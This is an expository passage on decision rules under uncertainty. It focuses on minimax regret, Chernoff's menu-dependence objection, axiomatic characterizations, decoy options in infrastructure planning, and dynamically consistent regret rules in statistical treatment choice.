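The theorem is only as persuasive as the bonus axiom. Puppe and Schlag think this axiom has little intuitive appeal, and in *Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent* (2006) they follow Chernoff in using a condition about unavoidable risk instead. Suppose there is an even chance that the choice will not count, in which case the decision maker will receive 20 in state 1 and 0 in state 2. The expected payoffs become (16, 4.5) for Q and (14, 6) for R. Maximin payoff now favours R, but minimax regret still favours Q because every regret is halved.

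Puppe and Schlag also found that Milnor's theorems assume, without stating it, that the same payoffs are possible in every state. A firm's best possible result in a recession may be below its worst in a boom. Suppose the only possible payoffs are 0 and 1 in the recession, and 10, 20 and 25 in the boom. Maximin payoff selects (1, 10) over (0, 20) because its payoff in the recession is 1 unit higher. A rule based only on payoffs in the boom would select (0, 20), but it would also meet all Milnor's axioms for maximin, because indifference to names does not restrict the rule when payoffs cannot be swapped between states. The axioms for minimax regret have the same gap. Puppe and Schlag prove that both characterizations hold, with their conditions on added risk, if the ranges of possible payoffs overlap enough.

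They apply the same treatment to maximin joy, a mirror image of minimax regret. This rule measures each payoff from the worst one available in its state and picks the option whose smallest gain is largest. Q and R tie, each with a smallest gain of 0. Adding F lowers the worst payoff in state 1 from 8 to 0, which raises R's smallest gain to 3 and leaves Q's at 0, so the rule now picks R alone. F changes the choice here because its payoff in state 1 is very bad, whereas under minimax regret it does so because its payoff in state 2 is very good.

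### Which axiom to give up

Arrow and Hurwicz (1977), in *An optimality criterion for decision-making under ignorance*, keep the repeated-state axiom because they take complete ignorance to mean having no fixed list of states. They also keep full independence, and accept the consequence that only the best and worst payoffs can matter. These axioms exclude equal weights and minimax regret.

The economist Ken Binmore also insists on independence. In *A minimal extension of Bayesian decision theory*, Binmore (2015) calls minimax regret "a non-starter" as a theory of rational decision because it violates independence. He builds his own theory on a form of the Hurwicz rule. In an earlier book, he also rejected equal weights, arguing that a completely ignorant person has no reason to treat the two copies of a repeated state as separate, equally probable states.

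Gustafsson (2022), in *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature*, replies that this objection to equal weights applies to every plausible rule, since all of them are sensitive to how the decision maker divides the states. His argument uses the tie between (8, 8, 12) and (8, 12, 12), with payoffs of 1 and 2 in place of 8 and 12. The second option is never worse and is better in one state, so it should rank higher. But any rule that satisfies full independence, consistent rankings, indifference to names and the repeated-state axiom must rank the two equally. Gustafsson therefore rejects the repeated-state axiom.

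By his count, minimax regret violates two requirements, independence and this stronger form of dominance. The options (2, 1, 1), (1, 2, 2) and (2, 2, 1) show the second violation. The best payoff is 2 in every state, so each option has a largest regret of 1 and all three tie, although the third is never worse than the first and is better in state 2. If (1, 2, 2) is unavailable, the third option has no regret and wins. With only two options, minimax regret always selects one that is never worse and sometimes better, so this failure also depends on which other options are available. A rule for breaking ties would fix it, but would not stop F from changing the choice between Q and R.

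Anyone who drops the repeated-state axiom and weights states equally needs a principled way to count states. Gustafsson considers treating two states as distinct only if some possible option has different outcomes in them. He warns against replacing "possible" with "available", because the count would then depend on the menu. Suppose that state 2 has two parts, and that Q and R each pay the same in both. With only Q and R available, there would be two states, and equal weights would favor Q. Adding an option that pays 0 in state 1, 0 in the first part of state 2 and 1 in the second would make three states, and equal weights would favor R, as they do when state 2 is listed twice. The new option is worse than both Q and R in every state, yet adding it would reverse the choice. Under minimax regret, adding such an option cannot do this. Counting by possible options avoids the problem, but Gustafsson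 expects it to increase the number of states enormously, since almost any way of splitting a state probably makes a difference to the outcome of some possible option.

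## The planner with one menu: later defences of regret

Public planners often use minimax regret, sometimes calling it "least worst regret", to compare investments that will last for decades. They work with costs instead of payoffs and call the states "scenarios", so an option's regret in a scenario is its cost minus the lowest cost of any option in that scenario. As Anderson and Zachary explain, the rule appeals to public bodies because it needs no probabilities and follows a fixed procedure, which protects them from suspicions of favouritism. But the firms that want the work often propose the options, and a firm can propose one it does not expect to build.

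### Steering the choice

Anderson and Zachary prove that if an option is strictly the cheapest in some scenario, adding a suitably designed second option can make the first one the minimax regret choice. Suppose a planner is comparing a cable, a battery and a gas plant over three scenarios, and D and E are two options designed in this way.

| Option | Costs | Largest regret, no extra option | With D (18, 3, 18) | With E (20, 20, 1) |
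|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cable | 10, 16, 15 | 6 | 13 | 14 |
| Battery | 14, 10, 17 | 7 | 7 | 16 |
| Gas plant | 18, 19, 10 | 9 | 16 | 9 |
| Extra option | – | – | 8 | 10 |

The rule picks the cable from the original three options, the battery if D is added, and the gas plant if E is added, but it never picks D or E.

The gas plant's largest regret outside scenario 3 is 9, so E is designed to cost 9 less than the gas plant in scenario 3. The gas plant's regret there becomes 9, and the other old options have higher regrets because they cost more. In scenarios 1 and 2, E costs over 9 more than the cheapest option, so the old regrets stay the same and E's own largest regret exceeds 9. The same method works for any option that is strictly cheapest in some scenario. The published proof uses a formula for the discount that can make it too small, but a discount equal to the option's largest regret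 in the other scenarios is always large enough.

Anderson and Zachary also consider projects that a planner can combine freely. Over three scenarios, project X costs −1, −1 and 1, Y costs 1, −2 and −2, and Z costs 0, 3 and −2, where a negative cost is a saving. If only X and Y are available, the planner builds both, with a largest regret of 1. If Z is available too, the planner builds only Y. Z lowers the best attainable cost in the third scenario by 2, which raises the largest regret of building X and Y to 3. Building Y alone still has a largest regret of 2. A firm that wanted to stop X could therefore propose Z.

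National Grid, which ran Britain's electricity system, used minimax regret in its yearly assessment of which network reinforcements to start. Anderson and Zachary warn that firms could game this kind of selection, but they give no example of a firm doing so.

National Grid also used the rule to recommend how much generating capacity to secure. Its 2015 report, for the winter of 2019–20, valued expected unmet demand at £17,000 per megawatt-hour and put the cost of new capacity at £49,000 per megawatt. The rule gave 47.8 gigawatts. Adding more capacity levels to the menu would not change this figure if the menu already included the cheapest level for each scenario. The two most extreme of the 19 scenarios determined the result, so the influence lay with whoever wrote the scenarios. A government-appointed panel was still raising concerns about such extremes in 2021.

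To counter gaming, Anderson and Zachary suggest measuring each cost against the median cost in its scenario instead of the lowest. Their steering result then fails, because a single extreme option can move a median only a limited distance. But this gives little protection on a short menu. In the example above, the median version also picks the cable at first, the battery once D is added and the gas plant once E is added. Someone who can add as many options as are already on the menu can move the median as far as they like.

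A more general repair would need probabilities. Anderson and Zachary consider any continuous score that is based on an option's regrets and never improves when a regret rises. They prove that if changing a third option's costs never alters the ranking of the other two, the planner must be minimizing expected cost under some set of probabilities. A change in the third option can raise the other two options' regrets in one scenario by the same amount. For the ranking to survive every such change, the planner must trade regret in one scenario against regret in another at a constant rate, and these rates act as probabilities.

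### Manski's answer

Charles Manski, an econometrician, questions why a planner should care about consistency between menus. In *Partial Prescriptions For Decisions With Partial Knowledge*, Manski (2008) imagines advising a farmer who must plant corn, plant soy or leave the land fallow. The farmer wants as much profit as possible from this decision, so what he would do if he could not plant soy is irrelevant. Manski concludes that advice should serve the decision maker's aims in the problem at hand, a principle he calls "respect for actuality" and later "actualist rationality".

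When there are no probabilities, he thinks the one requirement everyone should accept is to avoid dominated options, meaning those that are no better than some alternative in any state and worse in at least one. He notes that Chernoff stated the objection in a few sentences, as a feeling about what a reasonable rule should do, and did not show that minimax regret harms anyone who uses it. Manski (2023), in *Credible Social Planning Under Uncertainty*, adds that when the rule picks a single option, that option is never dominated. An option that dominated it would have a maximum regret no larger, so the rule would have picked that option too.

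Manski makes a similar case against requiring pairwise choices to form a ranking. Suppose corn earns 2 per field in one state and loses 1 in the other, soy does the reverse, and fallow land earns nothing. A farmer has three fields. The first can take corn or soy, the second can take soy or lie fallow, and the third can take corn or lie fallow. If he plants corn in the first and soy in the second, and leaves the third fallow, he earns 1 in either state. These choices form a cycle, with corn over soy, soy over fallow and fallow over corn. Yet the only plans that guarantee a profit are this one and its opposite (soy in the first, the second fallow and corn in the third), and they also have the smallest maximum regret.

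The cycle makes sense here because the farmer is diversifying across three fields. If he must commit to a choice for each field but can use only one, all eight plans have the same largest regret, so the cycle is permissible but has no advantage.

Manski defends minimax regret without recommending it. He regards any undominated choice as rational, so by his standard it would also be rational to choose the undominated option that comes first alphabetically. He would describe the consequences of several rules to the farmer and let the farmer choose among them.

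Chernoff's complaint can also arise within a single menu. Someone choosing from Q, R and F can ask why F's payoff of 16 should count against Q when F itself ranks last. Manski acknowledges that minimax regret uses an option's payoffs separately in this way, since its benchmark is the best payoff in each state. He formulates a stricter principle, under which a rule may consider each option only as a whole. Minimax regret violates this principle, but he does not think a reasonable rule has to satisfy it.

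### When the menu is in dispute

Manski assumes the decision maker knows the menu, but a planner often does not. If E is a sham, respect for actuality requires the planner to remove it and build the cable. If E is feasible, it belongs on the menu and minimax regret selects the gas plant. The planner cannot use dominance to choose between the cable and the gas plant, since neither is dominated on either menu. The planner also cannot discard E as dominated, because it is the cheapest option in scenario 3.

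If the planner cannot tell whether E is feasible, they can make this part of the state, so that each scenario has one version in which E is feasible and one in which it is not. The cable's regret in scenario 3 is then 14 if E is feasible and 5 if it is not. Minimax regret depends only on the larger figure, so it again selects the gas plant. This happens however unlikely E is to be feasible, because the rule does not weight regrets by probability.

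Even with an agreed list of projects, it can be unclear what counts as one decision. Anderson and Zachary describe two identical projects. Building one costs 3 in scenario A and nothing in B, while not building it costs nothing in A and 4 in B. Considered separately, each project should be built, because 3 is less than 4. Considered together, building both risks a regret of 6, building neither risks 8, and building just one risks 4, so only one should be built. Minimising the worst cost gives the same results, so the problem is not specific to regret. Two departments that both respect actuality could still reach different decisions about the same projects if one considered them separately and the other together.

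### Axioms for choosing from menus

Other defenders accept that rules should satisfy axioms and look for a plausible set that minimax regret satisfies. Milnor did this in 1951. In 2008 the economist Takashi Hayashi gave axioms that, according to Anderson and Zachary, only regret-based rules can satisfy. Stoye (2011), in *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences*, brought several versions of the rule into one framework. Hayashi and Stoye both describe what a person would choose from each menu.

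Lim and Park restate one of Stoye's sets of axioms. Its main requirements are:

- If the rule picks an option, it also picks any other that is at least as good in every state.
- Mixing every option on the menu with the same further option, in the same proportion, does not change the choice.
- Restricted independence holds, as in Milnor's list.
- If the rule picks two options, it also picks any mixture of them that is on the menu.
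- Full independence holds for options whose payoffs are the same in every state.

Together with some technical conditions, these axioms imply that the decision maker acts as if they had a set of probability distributions over the states, found each option's largest expected regret under any distribution in the set, and picked the option for which it was smallest. Savage's rule is the special case in which the set contains every possible distribution.

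Stoye treats failures of full independence as the mark of ambiguity, meaning uncertainty that no single distribution captures. If there is only one distribution, each option's expected regret is the expected best payoff, which is the same for every option, minus that option's own expected payoff. Minimizing expected regret is then the same as maximizing expected payoff, and unchosen options don't affect the choice.

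In the example with Q, R and F, Q has the highest expected payoff with or without F if state 1 has a probability of exactly 0.5. If the probability could instead be anything from 0.3 to 0.7, the largest expected regret without F is 2.1 for Q and 2.8 for R, so the choice is Q. With F, it is 4.9 for Q and 4 for R, so the choice is R. Narrowing the range to between 0.45 and 0.55 removes the reversal, because Q's largest expected regret with F is then 3.85, which is below R's 4.

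The reversal disappears because Q has a higher expected payoff than R under every distribution in the narrower range. Under any one distribution, the gap between two options' expected regrets equals the gap between their expected payoffs, whatever else is on the menu. An added option can therefore reverse the order of Q and R only if Q has the higher expected payoff under some distributions and R under others. This limits Chernoff's objection, though less so for Savage's version, where each option has the higher expected payoff under some distribution unless one dominates the other.

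Maximin payoff, the main rival to minimax regret, drops a different axiom. Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler characterized a version that picks the option with the highest worst-case expected payoff over a set of distributions. *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (2013) explains that this rule does not depend on the menu, but meets the common-mixing axiom only when the option mixed in pays the same in every state. In the earlier example, adding an even chance that the choice would not count moved maximin payoff from Q to R but left minimax regret at Q. Someone deciding between the rules must therefore choose whether to let unavailable options or common risks affect the choice.

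A theorem like Stoye's shows that anyone who accepts all the axioms must use minimax regret. It gives Chernoff no reason to accept restricted independence in place of the full condition, since he objected to exactly the cases that the restriction leaves out. *Maximin Safety* uses the same method to derive a rival rule, maximin joy (which it calls maximin safety), by replacing restricted independence with a condition about options that are never strictly worst. The paper judges the two rules comparably reasonable, although only minimax regret is immune to the decoy effect.

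### Choices made in stages

When someone decides in stages, the menu shrinks, so they actually face different menus. Halpern and Leung (2015), in *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems*, ask whether options given up earlier should still count towards regret. Their example is a student with an exam in two days, which may be easy or hard. Her payoffs below use numbers that fit their conditions.

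| Plan | Easy exam | Hard exam | Largest regret, all three plans | Largest regret, after playing on day 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study both days | 0 | 10 | 7 | – |
| Play, then study | 4 | 4 | 6 | 3 |
| Play both days | 7 | 2 | 8 | 2 |

On the first day the student decides to play that day and study the next. By the second day she can no longer study on both days. If she ignores that lost option, the best available payoff for a hard exam falls from 10 to 4, and she prefers to play again even though she has learned nothing new. This is Chernoff's reversal, but here her own first step removed the unchosen option.

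If she still counts the lost option, her regrets stay at 6 and 8, and she studies as planned. Halpern and Leung prove that this works generally when no new information arrives. The benchmark is fixed, so each plan keeps the same score, and losing other plans cannot change the order of those that remain. But two people with the same beliefs and the same remaining options may then choose differently because of what each gave up earlier. Many decision theorists consider this irrational because they think only what can still happen should matter.

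Alternatively, the student can anticipate that she will change her mind. She then knows that she will not carry out the plan to play and then study, so she compares the other two plans. Studying on both days has a largest regret of 7, and the other plan has 8, so she studies on both days.

Respect for actuality does not settle which approach she should take. Manski confines his argument to one-off choices, though he says someone facing a known sequence should take the later choices into account. On the first day, that advice supports treating the two days as one problem. On the second, the menu she actually faces has only two options, and playing has the smaller maximum regret.

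New information can cause reversals even if the menu never changes. Suppose a fair coin has landed out of sight, and the options are a bet that pays 10 on heads, a bet that pays 9 on tails, and a certain 4. Their expected regrets are 4.5, 5 and 5.5, so the decision maker chooses the bet on heads. The decision maker then learns whether the coin matches a second coin of completely unknown bias. Either answer makes the probability of heads completely unknown. The largest expected regrets become 9, 10 and 6, so a decision maker who doesn't randomize switches to the certain 4 whichever answer they get.

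Halpern and Leung give conditions on the set of distributions that prevent such reversals, as long as lost options still count. They also report Hayashi's 2011 result that, if lost options do not count, avoiding reversals requires the decision maker to have a single distribution at every stage after the first. At those stages, minimizing regret is the same as maximizing expected payoff.

### The consistent rule of 2026

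Lim and Park study the same difficulty in statistics, where a plan specifies what to do for each possible set of data. They call a rule dynamically consistent if the decision maker, after seeing any data they had given nonzero probability, still considers the planned action best by the standard they use at that point.

Their main example, from earlier work by Stoye, is a trial that assigns 1,100 patients to two treatments by tossing a fair coin. The old treatment succeeds for 550 of 1,000 patients and the new one for 99 of 100, yet the minimax regret plan selects the old treatment. In effect, each success of the new treatment and each failure of the old one counts as a vote for the new. That gives 99 + 450 = 549 votes for the new treatment, against 551 for the old.

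A fair coin would almost never divide the patients so unevenly, so this flaw barely affects the plan's performance as judged in advance. But anyone defending the choice after seeing the data would have to believe that the success rates differ by only about 2.3 percentage points, when the observed difference is 44 points.

Milder cases occur in practice. Lim and Park reanalyse an experiment that told some Saudi men how many other men support women working outside the home. In one subgroup, 7 of the 30 men who received this information signed their wives up for a job-matching service, compared with 1 of the 16 who did not. A conventional one-sided test at the 5% level supports giving the information, but the minimax regret plan is to withhold it. Lim and Park found 18 such disagreements among many overlapping subgroups, although 16 of them appear only at the looser 10% level.

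Their alternative has two ingredients: a probability $\mu(z)$ for each possible data set $z$, and a set $P_z$ of distributions over the states that the decision maker will consider after seeing $z$. The plan $\delta$ then minimizes

$$\sum_z \mu(z)\,\max_{\pi\in P_z}\sum_s \pi(s)\Big[\max_a u(a,s)-u(\delta(z),s)\Big].$$

For each data set, the decision maker finds the largest expected regret of the planned action, then averages these figures over the data sets. Each data set has its own term in the average, so the best plan contains the best action for each, and the decision maker has no reason to depart from it later. If $P_z$ covers a confidence interval centred on the estimated difference between two treatments, the rule picks whichever did better in the trial, which in the 1,100-patient example is the new treatment.

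Lim and Park derive this rule by adding two axioms to Stoye's. Full independence must hold for options whose payoffs depend only on the data, and the choice of action after one data set must not depend on what the plan prescribes after another. The first axiom requires probabilities for the data, which Savage's rule was designed to do without. Lim and Park reply that a researcher may have a good idea of what trial results usually look like without being able to assign probabilities to the underlying states. The probabilities for the data also have no effect on the final action if every plan is feasible.

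The choice of $P_z$ matters more, and the axioms don't determine it. The decision maker also gives up the original guarantee, because the consistent plan may not minimize the maximum regret as assessed before the data arrive.

The new rule does not remove Chernoff's reversal either, because after the data arrive it still measures regret against the best action available in each state. If the data leave the probability of state 1 anywhere between 0.3 and 0.7, adding F still changes the choice from Q to R.
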